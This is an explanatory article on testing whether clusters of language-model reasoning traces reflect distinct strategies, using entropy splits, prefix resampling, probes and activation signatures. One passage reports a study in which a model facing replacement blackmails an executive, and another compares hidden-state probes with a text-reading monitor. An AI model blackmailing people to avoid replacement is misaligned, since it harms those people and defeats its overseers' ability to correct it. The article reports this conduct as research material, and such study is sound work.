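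A low silhouette score is not conclusive either, particularly for embeddings with many dimensions. Suppose two groups vary equally in each of 50 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are 4.5 apart. Two random members of the same group are typically about $\sqrt{2 \times 50} = 10$ apart, and members of different groups about $\sqrt{100 + 4.5^2} \approx 11$ apart. The silhouette score is therefore about $1 - 10/11 \approx 0.09$, even though only about 1% of the items are closer to the other group's centre than to their own. The study of logic formulas also reduced its traces to 50 dimensions, so its score of 0.088 doesn't rule out two groups. The example doesn't show that the traces had two groups, because real text does not vary equally in every dimension.

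### Better comparisons

A silhouette score should be compared with the score the same procedure would produce on data without clusters. Randomly assigned groups are a poor baseline because k-means forms compact groups, so it will outscore them on almost any data, including data spread evenly along a scale.

In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) compared clusters of models' internal activity with random groupings. Across 40 combinations of model and problem source, the clusters' silhouette scores ranged from 0.123 to 0.323, and each was higher than the scores of all 200 random groupings with the same group sizes. Clusters based on the text of the same traces also passed this test, but 82% of them drew more than 70% of their members from a single topic. (One of the five sources had only one topic, so its clusters met that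 threshold automatically.) Passing the test therefore doesn't show whether clusters reflect strategy or topic. Traces on a single question all share a topic, but they could still cluster by length or notation rather than strategy.

Goudarzi and colleagues also asked judges to name the approach shared by five traces near the centre of each cluster, and mixed in sets of five drawn at random from other clusters. The random sets check whether judges will find a common approach in any five traces. The test doesn't show that there are gaps between clusters, because even if traces varied gradually, five neighbouring ones would resemble one another more than five random ones.

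Simulated data provide a stricter comparison. A researcher can generate points from a single cloud with the same centre and spread as the real embeddings, then run the whole procedure on them, including the choice of the number of clusters. Repeating this many times shows how often data without clusters score as high as the real traces. For the evenly spread scale, the simulated scores would also be about 0.63, so the real score would no longer stand out.

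Another test is to cluster several random subsets of the traces and check whether traces that appear in more than one subset stay together. If they don't, the clusters are suspect. But stability is weaker evidence than it seems. When traces are spread evenly along a scale, k-means splits them near the midpoint every time, so the groups are stable even though no gap separates them. If the traces filled a disc evenly, the cut could run in any direction and the groups would change between subsets. Stability therefore needs the same comparison with simulated data.

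Researchers can also shuffle the final answers among the traces on a question while leaving the groups alone. This tests whether the groups are related to the answers, which matters more for explaining disagreement than whether there are gaps between them. If $n$ traces fall into $k$ groups, the groups will account for an average share of

$$\frac{k - 1}{n - 1}$$

of the variance in a right-or-wrong answer after shuffling. With 100 traces, two groups account for about 1% by chance and 20 groups for about 19%. A researcher who found that 20 groups explained 25% of the variance would have learned much less than the figure suggests. Shuffling can't detect groups that a judge made by looking at the answers, because the association in that case is real but circular.

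Clusters can differ in error rate without being distinct strategies. If traces range gradually from mostly algebra to mostly geometry, and errors become more common along the way, dividing them anywhere near the middle will produce groups with different error rates. That difference is real, but the number of strategies reflects the researcher's choice rather than a fact about the model.

### A checklist

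| Test | Result that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Have two people label pairs of traces, including wrong ones | Kappa is low for the subject or kind of pair being studied |
| Compare the method with those labels, counting disputed pairs separately | The method matches only the undisputed pairs, but the conclusion depends on fine distinctions |
| Paraphrase some traces and change their notation | The paraphrases move to other groups |
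| Add a slip to some correct traces | The altered traces leave their strategy's group |
| Swap the final answers of some traces | The groups change |
| Use another judge and another reasonable prompt | The explanation for the disagreement changes, even if the groups look similar |
| Cluster a fresh sample from the same model | A common strategy disappears or splits |
| Run the whole procedure on simulated data without clusters | The simulated data score as high, or are as stable, as the real traces |
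| Shuffle the answers among the traces | The groups explain about as much as before |
| Measure trained models with a judge that played no part in their training | Only the training judge finds more strategies |

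## How much disagreement comes from strategies and how much from slips

Once the clusters pass such checks, a researcher can estimate how much of the variation in a model's answers is associated with its choice of strategy and how much remains within each strategy. But to learn whether the choice of strategy changes the answer, the researcher has to intervene, for example by restarting the model from a point in its trace and sampling what follows.

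### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

A simple way to describe the traces on one question is to suppose that the model first chooses a strategy $z$ with probability $\pi(z)$ and then carries it out, sometimes making errors. If $p(a \mid z)$ is the probability that strategy $z$ ends in answer $a$, the probability of the answer is

$$p(a) = \sum_z \pi(z)\, p(a \mid z).$$

Statisticians call this a mixture model. It is a simplification, because a language model has no separate step for choosing a strategy, and some traces use several strategies.

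*From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) trains a model to first write a short outline of its strategy, without detailed calculation or a final answer, and then carry it out. An outline's quality is the probability that a fixed model reaches the right answer when following it. A model's accuracy is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often it chooses each strategy, so the model can improve by choosing better strategies or by executing them better.

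Take the puzzle about siblings, where the right answer is 10 and the most common wrong answer is 7. Suppose that 60 of 100 traces set up equations (strategy P) and 40 try small numbers until the conditions seem to fit (strategy Q), with these results:

| | Answer 10 | Answer 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy P | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Strategy Q | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Strategy P is right 90% of the time and strategy Q 15% of the time, which gives an overall accuracy of 60%.

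### Splitting the answer entropy

The entropy of the answers, $H(A)$, divides exactly into two parts:

$$H(A) = I(A;Z) + H(A \mid Z), \qquad H(A \mid Z) = \sum_z \pi(z)\, H(A \mid Z = z).$$

$H(A \mid Z)$ is the average entropy within the strategies. The mutual information, $I(A;Z)$, is how much knowing the strategy reduces the entropy.

In the example, 60 traces answer 10 and 40 answer 7, so $H(A) = 0.971$ bits. The entropy is 0.469 bits within strategy P and 0.610 within strategy Q. Weighting these by the size of each group gives

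$$H(A \mid Z) = 0.6 \times 0.469 + 0.4 \times 0.610 = 0.525, \qquad I(A;Z) = 0.971 - 0.525 = 0.446.$$

Strategy therefore explains 46% of the disagreement, in the statistical sense of "explains".

This calculation distinguishes the three hypothetical sets of base-16 traces, which had the same vote and the same entropy, 0.88 bits. In set A, every trace counts digits, so strategy explains none of the entropy. In set B, conversion always gives 19 and counting always gives 20, so strategy explains all of it. In set C, conversion always works and 30 of the 65 counting traces fail, so strategy explains 0.23 bits, or 27%.

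On average, knowing the strategy cannot make the answer less predictable. *DualSpec* (2026) applies this to AI agents that do research on the web, treating an agent's whole reasoning as $z$. Knowing the reasoning made search queries much more predictable but had little effect on the choice of page to open, which was already predictable. Likewise, strategy cannot explain more disagreement than there is, so the percentage it explains means little without $H(A)$. Treating the whole trace as $z$ would explain all the disagreement on any question, because the trace includes the answer.

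The split also does not explain why the answers vary. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same algebra to repeated trials in which a model ranks its own candidate answers. It separates the average entropy within a trial from the remainder across trials, but explicitly does not claim that these parts identify the source of the uncertainty.

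### How much clusters explain by chance

Meaningless clusters explain some of the entropy by chance, just as they explain some of the variance in right-or-wrong answers. With $k$ clusters, $m$ possible answers and $n$ traces, a standard approximation for this chance contribution is

$$\frac{(k-1)(m-1)}{2n \ln 2} \text{ bits}.$$

For 10 clusters, two answers and 20 traces, the approximation gives 0.32 bits, which is too low because it assumes that each cluster contains many traces. Suppose the clusters are ten pairs and each answer appears ten times. If the answers are assigned to the traces at random, a pair contains two different answers with probability 10/19. Such a pair has an entropy of 1 bit, and a pair with matching answers has an entropy of 0. The average entropy within clusters is therefore 0.53 bits, and the meaningless clusters explain the other 0.47 bits, almost half of the total.

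Shuffling the answers among the traces shows how large a result chance can produce. The ten pairs explain at least 0.6 bits in 43% of all possible shuffles and at least 0.8 bits in 7%, so a real result of 0.8 bits out of 1 would miss the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. With two strategies and 100 traces, as in the siblings example, chance contributes only about 0.007 bits, far too little to explain the 0.446 bits there.

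### When one strategy is simply less reliable

A strategy can also predict the answer only because the model carries it out less reliably than another. Suppose the siblings traces contain the same numbers of right and wrong answers as before, but the wrong ones are spread evenly over 20 different numbers, whichever strategy the model used. The total entropy rises to 2.70 bits. The mutual information between strategy and answer is still 0.446 bits, as it was when all the wrong answers were 7, because strategy predicts whether the answer is right but not which wrong answer appears.

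The two cases call for different explanations, so the wrong answers within each strategy need to be examined separately. Scattered wrong answers suggest slips. If all 34 failures of strategy Q give 7, a rival line of argument or a systematic error is more likely. This is only a clue, since some slips, such as forgetting the leading zero, always produce the same wrong answer. A multiple-choice question with four options also limits scatter, because it has only three possible wrong answers.

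Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* that how often a strategy appears in good solutions is a poor guide to how reliably a model can use it. They collected 4,895 competition problems, each with a human solution and a model's solution, and matched the methods in the solutions to 30 standard strategies. They then gave two small models (7 and 8 billion parameters) each strategy on its own as a hint and measured how often the models reached the right answer.

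The popular strategies did not always work best. Hints to set up coordinates or divide a problem into cases often helped more when they came from a model's solution. Hints to use similar triangles or prime factorization worked more reliably when they came from a human's solution, although models seldom used those strategies themselves. A system that chose hints by their estimated success rate raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on the 2025 AIME.

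Liang and colleagues estimate a success rate from a few attempts by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which keeps a short lucky run from looking like certainty. Three successes in four attempts, for example, give $4/6 \approx 0.67$ instead of 0.75. Their measure only approximates $p(\text{correct} \mid z)$, because a model may ignore the hint and still succeed, and a strategy it chooses unprompted may suit it better than one it is told to use.

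### An experiment with known strategies

On ordinary questions, nobody knows the true strategies, so clustering mistakes also distort the estimate of how much disagreement comes from strategies and how much from slips. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, avoided this problem by training models on puzzles where a program can identify the strategy directly from the trace.

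Each puzzle lists a starting stock of resources, a goal and some rules for converting resources. In one, the stock is one unit each of A, B and C, the goal is G, and the rules are:

- r0: A and B make D
- r1: A and C make X
- r2: C and D make G
- r3: D makes E
- r4: C and E make G.

Using r0 and then r2 reaches the goal, while starting with r1 leads to a dead end. The model writes out its search and marks each stock it reaches as NEW, or as DUP (duplicate) if it has already reached that stock by another route. For example, using r0, then r3, then r4 also leads to G, so a search that has already found G through r2 should mark this second arrival as DUP.

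The two strategies are breadth-first search, which explores stocks in the order it found them, and depth-first search, which always continues from the stock it found most recently.

The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 20,000 puzzles, using solutions of both kinds without labelling them. It solved 99.2% of 1,000 new puzzles. When it attempted each of 200 puzzles eight times, it produced at least one correct search of each kind on 189 of them (94.5%). Models trained on only one strategy never produced both.

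The mixture model also predicts what should happen within a trace. If $h$ is the trace so far, the probability that it is following strategy $z$ is

$$p(z \mid h) = \frac{\pi(z)\, p(h \mid z)}{\sum_j \pi(j)\, p(h \mid j)}.$$

If two strategies are equally common and the text so far is four times as likely under the first, the probability of the first is 80%. In these puzzles, a single move that occurs only in breadth-first search raises the probability of that strategy to 100%. A model that has learned the mixture of strategies should therefore continue with breadth-first search after that move.

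At six points in training, a program checked between 819 and 959 traces from the 4-billion-parameter model and found no switch of strategy before the first error. It checked only traces with at least two moves that revealed the strategy, so it could have missed switches in traces that failed early. The only switch before a first error in the comparison came from a model trained on depth-first search alone. When the program also read past the first error, it found two switches in the model trained on both strategies. Using the same looser count early in a separate set of training runs, it found 43 switches in 4,000 traces.

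Most failures came from losing track of the search. Li and colleagues located 5,318 first errors in 24,000 traces from models of four sizes at different stages of training. About 92% of these errors were at steps where the model should have written NEW or DUP, although only 57% of all steps were of this kind. Choosing which stock to explore next, which defines the strategy, was the first error only 63 times in about 640,000 opportunities.

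Even so, the strategies were not equally reliable. Early in training, on the harder puzzles, a model that had learned only breadth-first search succeeded 15.4% of the time, while one that had learned only depth-first search succeeded 66.6% of the time. Length is probably one reason. In the fully trained models, a breadth-first trace had about 145 steps where the model had to write NEW or DUP, compared with about 46 in a depth-first trace. If a model made an error at one in every thousand of those steps, it would fail on

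$$1 - 0.999^{145} \approx 13.5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.999^{46} \approx 4.5\%$$

of the two kinds of trace. Strategy would then help to predict failure even if every failure were an independent slip. Longer traces also meant that the breadth-first model saw fewer puzzles for the same amount of training text.

Strategies are unusually easy to tell apart in these puzzles. Solutions written in ordinary language can share long openings even when their strategies differ, and a good solution may change strategy on purpose.

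### Errors that return on a second attempt

To find out what would have happened without the error, Li and colleagues took 767 traces in which the model had first gone wrong by confusing NEW and DUP. They returned the same model to the point just before the error and had it continue four times with each of three levels of help:

| Help at the failed step | Search and final plan both correct | Final plan works |
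|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 87.1% |
| The word NEW or DUP | 44.5% | 87.7% |
| The whole step | 45.4% | 87.7% |

A single word provided almost all the benefit, but it hardly affected the final plan, which usually worked anyway because many puzzles can be solved in several ways. An error in the trace may not change the answer, so counting errors can exaggerate how much they contribute to disagreement.

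The researchers describe these as local execution errors, but judging by their figures, many seem to have been systematic errors rather than slips. If the model finishes correctly 44.5% of the time once it is past the step, its unaided success rate of 16.5% implies that it got past the step in only about $16.5 / 44.5 \approx 37\%$ of attempts and went wrong there again in the other 63%. This estimate is rough because it treats all 767 cases alike, but the same calculation gives 56% to 69% across the four model sizes.

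Choosing steps where the model has already failed will raise this rate. But models went wrong at only about 0.3% of NEW and DUP steps overall, so purely random slips would almost never repeat. The errors must have been concentrated at particular steps where the model usually failed.

Li and colleagues used a different test on natural-language traces. Two models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, answered the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond and 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder collection of expert questions. GPT-6-Astra located 3,197 errors in the incorrect traces. Another model turned each error into a short standalone question that included the facts needed to answer it. The model that made the error then tried that question four times.

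The model answered the short question correctly all four times for 79% of the errors, and failed at least twice for 497 of them (15.6%). The researchers conclude that most of the errors were slips. But the short questions leave out the rest of the trace, where a misleading earlier sentence could cause the same error on every attempt. Correct answers therefore show that the model can perform the step in isolation, but they don't show that the error would rarely recur in context.

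The repairs put a corrected step back into the trace, and the models continued from there. They reached the right answer in 9.7% of these continuations, compared with 5.9% when they continued unaided from just before the error. On GPQA-Diamond the rate rose from 13.5% to 28.3%, but on HLE it rose by only 1.6 percentage points, probably because the models soon ran into other difficulties. The gain was similar whether the models had failed the short question at least twice (4.9 points) or fewer times (3.6 points).

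With only one repair per trace, fixing the earliest error gave 18.2% accuracy, fixing the error that recurred most on the short questions gave 15.2%, and fixing a random error gave 11.3%. The gap between the first two could be due to chance. These results also depend on GPT-6-Astra, which located the errors. A second model checked 48 of those errors and confirmed 42, but judged only 33 of the 42 repairs to be correct.

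Sometimes a model's token probabilities show how likely an error is to recur. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a puzzle in which football players swap positions. After Claire swaps with the right midfielder, a Llama model writes that she is now the left midfielder. The model gave "left" a probability of 77% and "right" 22%, so it would make this error on most attempts.

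Low probability alone does not identify such steps. Later in the same trace, the model began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 25%, but the alternatives "After" and "Now" led to the same conclusion. Wen and colleagues instead slightly change the embeddings of the preceding text and look for the tokens whose probabilities shift most. One version of this method located the first wrong step better than token probability did in all 12 comparisons. It can also find correct steps that may come out wrong on another attempt, which are missed when errors are counted only in wrong traces.

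### Prefix resampling as a causal test

In the siblings example, traces that try small numbers tend to answer 7, but the strategy may not cause the answer. The model might misread the puzzle, and the misreading might lead it to use trial and error and also produce the 7. Prefix resampling, which samples many continuations from the same partial trace, can separate these explanations. The continuations share any earlier misreading, and only random sampling determines which strategy each one uses next. If those that set up equations answer differently from those that try numbers, the difference must come from something after the shared text.

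Bogdan and colleagues apply this test to single sentences. For a sentence $S$, they generate 100 continuations from the text just before it and 100 from the text just after it. The model may write much the same sentence again, so they keep only the continuations from before $S$ that begin with a sentence $T$ of a different meaning. They then compare the two sets of answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

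$A'$ is the answer without the sentence and $A$ the answer with it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they differ. Suppose that without a sentence the model would answer 19 with probability 0.4 and 20 with probability 0.6, and that with it the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The importance is

$$0.4 \log_2 \frac{0.4}{0.9} + 0.6 \log_2 \frac{0.6}{0.1} \approx 1.08 \text{ bits}.$$

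In the base-16 trace, the expected accuracy falls steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth and rises sharply at the thirteenth, where the model starts converting to decimal. This is good evidence that choosing the conversion strategy changed the likely answer in that trace, an effect that forcing the model to answer immediately does not detect.

Across 20 traces from one model, sentences that made plans or expressed doubts about earlier work influenced the answer more than calculations did. When measured by forced answers, calculations appeared to have the largest effect. A calculation that almost always succeeds will score low on the first measure even if the answer depends on it, because another attempt would produce the same result. These averages do not measure what share of the disagreement comes from strategies. The researchers also chose problems that the model solved between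 25% and 75% of the time, where a single sentence can change the outcome most.

If "convert to decimal" is removed from sentence 13 of a reasoning trace, the model may propose the same idea again in sentence 20, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the idea does not reappear. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and measure its importance only in continuations where the idea never reappears.

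They tested this on a fictional scenario in which a model that is about to be replaced can blackmail an executive. The simpler measure gave every type of sentence about the same importance. When they kept only continuations in which the removed idea never returned, sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail, while sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. Because this filter selects traces by what the model wrote after the change, the traces it keeps may differ in other ways too, for example by being shorter.

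In many earlier studies, researchers wrote their own sentences and inserted them into traces. In the blackmail scenario, these sentences had little effect on the outcome, whereas sentences resampled from the model at the same point sometimes eliminated the blackmail. The advantage of resampled sentences was less clear in mathematics, where they changed the model's immediate plan in 55% of cases, compared with 65% for handwritten ones. A researcher who inserts "use trial and error" and sees no change has therefore learned little about traces in which the model chooses that strategy itself.

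The opening words of a response can also influence which strategy a model uses. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that beginning a response with a word such as "To" made models reason in shorter, more direct steps and perform better than with their usual long reasoning. The choice of approach correlated more with irrelevant features of the wording than with the structure of the problem. Some of the variation in strategy may therefore come from how a trace happens to begin.

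Macar and colleagues also combined resampling with clusters, which makes it possible to compare the same kind of step across many traces. They asked a small model whether to interview a job candidate, collected 500 traces for each version of a résumé, and continued each trace once from every sentence. After grouping similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé, they calculated each cluster's effect as

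$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\big[\,p(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})\,\big].$$

One continuation per sentence is too few to judge that sentence, but the average over a cluster can still be reliable. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified made rejection much more likely. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision. It would still rank near the top if clusters were ranked by how well they predict the answer, since 99% of the traces containing it ended in rejection.

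Some disagreements have no clear turning point. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and selected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They moved longer and longer parts of these traces to a version of the question without the hint. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually, with no jump at any single sentence. Such traces may disagree because of many small choices, none of which looks like a strategy or an error.

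Prefix resampling should leave average accuracy unchanged if the traces are chosen at random, cut at a fixed point and continued under the original conditions, because the new traces then follow the same distribution as the originals. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), however, accuracy fell sharply when an 8-billion-parameter model restarted from its 200th token. The paper attributes the fall to the first 200 tokens having already fixed the model's approach. That alone cannot lower the average, because the first 200 tokens fixed the approach in the original traces too. A fall suggests that the restart changed something else, such as the sampling settings, or that the chosen traces were not typical. Users of the method should first confirm that restarting leaves accuracy unchanged.

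### When wrong answers agree

Repeated errors can also make a model agree with itself on a wrong answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four AI agents ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching documents. An agent's sequence of actions roughly records its strategy, and a program can compare these sequences without a judge. Over ten runs, the agents averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences per question.

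Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Mehta attributes this to systematic errors, in which an early wrong action leads most runs to the same wrong answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61% of errors were on questions where the agent used at most two sequences, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. But on the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were correct but worded differently from the official answer.

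Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked how much of the agreement on wrong answers follows from a fixed preference for certain answers to each question. Their unit is a run of 32 or 50 samples, and they study runs in which the most common answer is wrong. The method works as follows:

1. They set one wrong run aside and use the other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model gives each answer.
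2. They simulate new runs by drawing every sample independently with those probabilities.
3. They keep the simulated runs whose most common answer is wrong and measure the average share of samples that gave that answer.
4. They divide this by the share in the real runs.

Suppose a model answers 7 to the siblings puzzle 60% of the time and 10 otherwise. In simulated runs of 50 votes where 7 wins, 7 gets about 61% of the votes on average. If 7 also gets 61% in the real runs, this fixed preference reproduces all of the agreement, but if 7 gets 80%, the preference reproduces only about 77%.

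For three sizes of GPT-4.1, a fixed preference reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59–78% on AIME problems. For five open models, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both sets, with estimates slightly above 100%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the excess to estimating the preferences from only a few runs.

The result for the open models is almost inevitable. The researchers used the same prompt and settings each time, so the samples are independent draws from one distribution. The preferences should reproduce the agreement, apart from estimation error.

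The GPT-4.1 data came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts, which could explain the gap. If half the prompts led the model to answer 7 with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, the average preference would be 60%, which predicts 61% agreement in wrong runs. But nearly all the wrong runs would come from the first half of the prompts, with about 90% agreement, so the average preference would reproduce only 68% of that agreement. When the researchers let preferences vary between runs, their simulations produced even more agreement on AIME than the real data showed. They cannot tell whether the gap comes from the GPT-4.1 models or from the way the data were collected.

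They also don't show why the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than others. A 60% share for 7 could come from a strategy that always fails, as in set B of the base-16 traces, or from a step that often goes wrong in a strategy that every trace uses, as in set A.

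## What the clusters suggest about how a model represents a problem

Traces on the base-16 problem fall into two main groups, those that count digits and those that convert to decimal. It is tempting to conclude that the model represents the problem in two ways. But the clusters describe only what the model writes. A conclusion about what happens inside it depends on three premises:

1. The text of a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer.
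2. Traces in different clusters come with different internal states.
3. Those states affect the answer.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, or activation, and the last layer's numbers determine the probabilities for the next token. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict properties such as the final answer from hidden states. They can also change the states by patching, which copies a state from one run into another, or by steering, which shifts a state in a chosen direction.

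Given the same text, a model computes the same hidden states every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. The only other randomness comes from sampling tokens. A hundred traces on one question therefore start from the same hidden states, and their states differ only after their text does. The second premise is then trivially true, since different text produces different states. It is informative only if the states group traces by strategy better than the text does, or reveal the strategy before a reader could identify it from the text.

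### Answers that come before the reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early a model's final answer can be predicted. They cut traces at many points and compared three methods: reading the hidden states with a probe, making the model answer at once, and having a second model, the monitor, predict the answer from the text alone. If the probe succeeds long before the monitor, the model has probably settled on an answer that its text does not yet reveal.

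The result depended on the questions. On MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning and the monitor caught up later. On the harder science questions in GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improved. A value near 0 means that the monitor, which reads the text, improved about as fast as the probe, which reads the hidden states. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

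On an easy question, then, two clusters of traces may be two ways of writing up an answer the model had from the start. Some of the gap comes from the monitor's instructions, which allowed it to mark the answer as not yet settled by the text. The probe also predicts only the answer, so its results cannot rule out that the later reasoning was a useful check. Still, the first premise is much safer for hard questions than for easy ones, and which questions are easy depends on the model. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe could predict the answer far earlier in the largest model than in the smallest.

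*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found a similar division. On simple tasks, early hidden states contained a rough idea of the answer. On tasks that required combining several steps, hidden states were almost useless for predicting the answer until the last one or two steps.

Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost exclusively in traces where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, but the two did not consistently happen at the same step. A switch from counting to converting may therefore indicate real uncertainty without marking the step where the model's internal prediction changed.

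Traces can also omit what influenced the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) considers a manipulation that changes a model's answer but never appears in its explanation. The model may have ignored the manipulated feature when it wrote the explanation, or used it without naming it, and the text is the same either way. The argument concerns explanations that follow an answer, but it applies to traces too. If a model partly remembers that hexadecimal 66666 has 19 binary digits and writes out a digit count anyway, a judge will group its trace with the counting traces.

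### A signature of the model's activity

To avoid relying on the text, Goudarzi and colleagues clustered traces by what happened inside the model. They used eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 3,800 mathematics problems from five sources, which ranged from grade-school word problems to competition mathematics. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model solves each problem once with greedy decoding.
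2. The researchers feed the problem and the finished solution back through the same model. This replay fixes the text, so they can record the activations at every token of the reasoning.
3. They summarize the activity of each module (a component of the network) in three numbers, and join the numbers for all the modules into one long list, the solution's signature.
4. They compress the signatures to 20 dimensions and group them with k-means, separately for each model and source. The silhouette score determines the number of clusters, between 5 and 12.

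Suppose that module $m$ produces a vector $h_{m,t}$ of $d_m$ numbers at token $t$, and let $R$ be the set of reasoning tokens. The first two numbers measure the average size of the activations:

$$a_m^{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} \frac{\lVert h_{m,t} \rVert_1}{d_m}, \qquad a_m^{\text{rms}} = \Big(\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} \frac{\lVert h_{m,t} \rVert_2^2}{d_m}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Here $\lVert h \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the vector and $\lVert h \rVert_2^2$ the sum of their squares. The third number also takes account of how sensitive the solution is to the module:

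$$\iota_m = a_m^{\text{abs}} \cdot \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_m} \mathcal{L} \rVert_2}{\lVert \theta_m \rVert_2 + \epsilon}.$$

The module's parameters are $\theta_m$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to its own reasoning tokens. The gradient $\nabla_{\theta_m} \mathcal{L}$ is large if small changes to the parameters would make the solution much more or less likely. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

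A signature records how active each module was over the whole solution, but not what the activations represented or in what order they occurred. For example, a module that produces (3, −1) at one token and (1, 3) at the next has an average size of 2 by the first formula and about 2.24 by the second. So does a module that produces (1, 3) first and (−3, 1) second. Two solutions could therefore have the same signature but represent their problems differently.

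### Approach and topic

The procedure produced 225 clusters across the 40 combinations of model and source. They scored better than random groupings, but almost any k-means clusters would.

Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, provide better evidence about what the clusters contain. A cluster counted as coherent if at least four of the five solutions nearest its centre followed the approach the judge named, and that approach was more specific than the topic or cut across topics. Claude found 82% of the clusters coherent and GPT-5.4 found 77%. For five solutions drawn at random from other clusters, the rates were 6% and 11%.

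One cluster contained word problems in which the model worked out several named quantities and then added them. For example, one solution multiplied the number of stains of each kind by the minutes each stain took, then added the results. Another cluster contained competition problems in precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory. In all five examples, the model turned the conditions into equations, eliminated variables and solved what remained.

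That second description is broad. On the siblings puzzle, it would cover both a trace that uses the correct equations and one that uses $b = s - 1$, the mistake that leads to 7. The clusters are also large. For the 1,200 problems from the MATH competition set, the procedure chose five clusters for every model, the minimum allowed, so each contained 240 solutions on average. The judges read five solutions from each cluster, all near its centre, and no people labelled the clusters.

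To check that the activations added something to the text, Goudarzi and colleagues also clustered the solutions by weighted word counts:

| Basis of the clusters | Clusters with more than 70% of members from one topic | Adjusted Rand index with topic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the solution | 81.8% | 0.38 |
| Activity signatures | 36.9% | 0.10 |

Without the grade-school source, which has only one topic, the figure for the signatures falls to 22.0%. For the two competition sources, a single topic dominated only one cluster in 86.

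Goudarzi and colleagues conclude that the text is organized by topic and the model's internal activity by approach, but the figures support a narrower claim. Word counts depend heavily on topic words such as "triangle" and "probability", so clusters based on them will tend to follow topic. The text also contains information about the approach, since the judges identified the approaches by reading it. A fairer comparison would have a judge group the solutions by approach, or have the judges rate the word-count clusters for coherence as well.

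### Asking for a different strategy

If the clusters depend on approach, changing the approach should move the solution to another cluster, and rewording the problem should not. Goudarzi and colleagues tested this with 50 problems. They wrote two paraphrases of each problem and a total of 130 prompts specifying particular valid strategies. They counted a shift whenever the strategy prompts for one problem fell into more than one cluster. They also measured how often a paraphrase stayed in the original prompt's cluster.

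The strategy prompts produced shifts on 60% to 96% of problems. In seven of the eight models, 70% to 84% of paraphrases stayed in their cluster, but in Mistral-7B only 48% did. The two measures are not directly comparable, because each paraphrase is counted separately, while a problem counts as shifted if just one of its several strategy prompts leaves the cluster.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a share $s$ of prompts would stay in the original cluster despite new wording, and the prompts behave independently, then three strategy prompts all stay with probability $s^3$. Wording alone could then produce shifts on up to $1 - s^3$ of problems:

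| Model | Paraphrases that stayed | Shifts that wording alone could produce | Shifts observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 63% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 41% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78% | 53% | 60% |
| Ministral-8B | 82% | 45% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 89% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 76% | 56% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 70% | 66% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 72% | 63% | 78% |

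Each problem had 2.6 strategy prompts on average, so the third column is somewhat too high. With two prompts, its first figure would be 48%. Every model still shifted more than wording would explain, but the evidence is strong for Ministral-8B and weak for the smallest Qwen model.

The prompts also changed what the models wrote. A request to use algebra produces more symbols, and a request to list cases produces more short repeated lines. Since the signature averages activity over the written tokens, it could reflect the kind of text rather than a plan behind it. Paraphrasing the question does not control for this, because the solution may hardly change. A better control would paraphrase the solution while keeping its method, replay the result through the model, and check whether its signature stays in the same cluster. This would be easy because the replay accepts any text.

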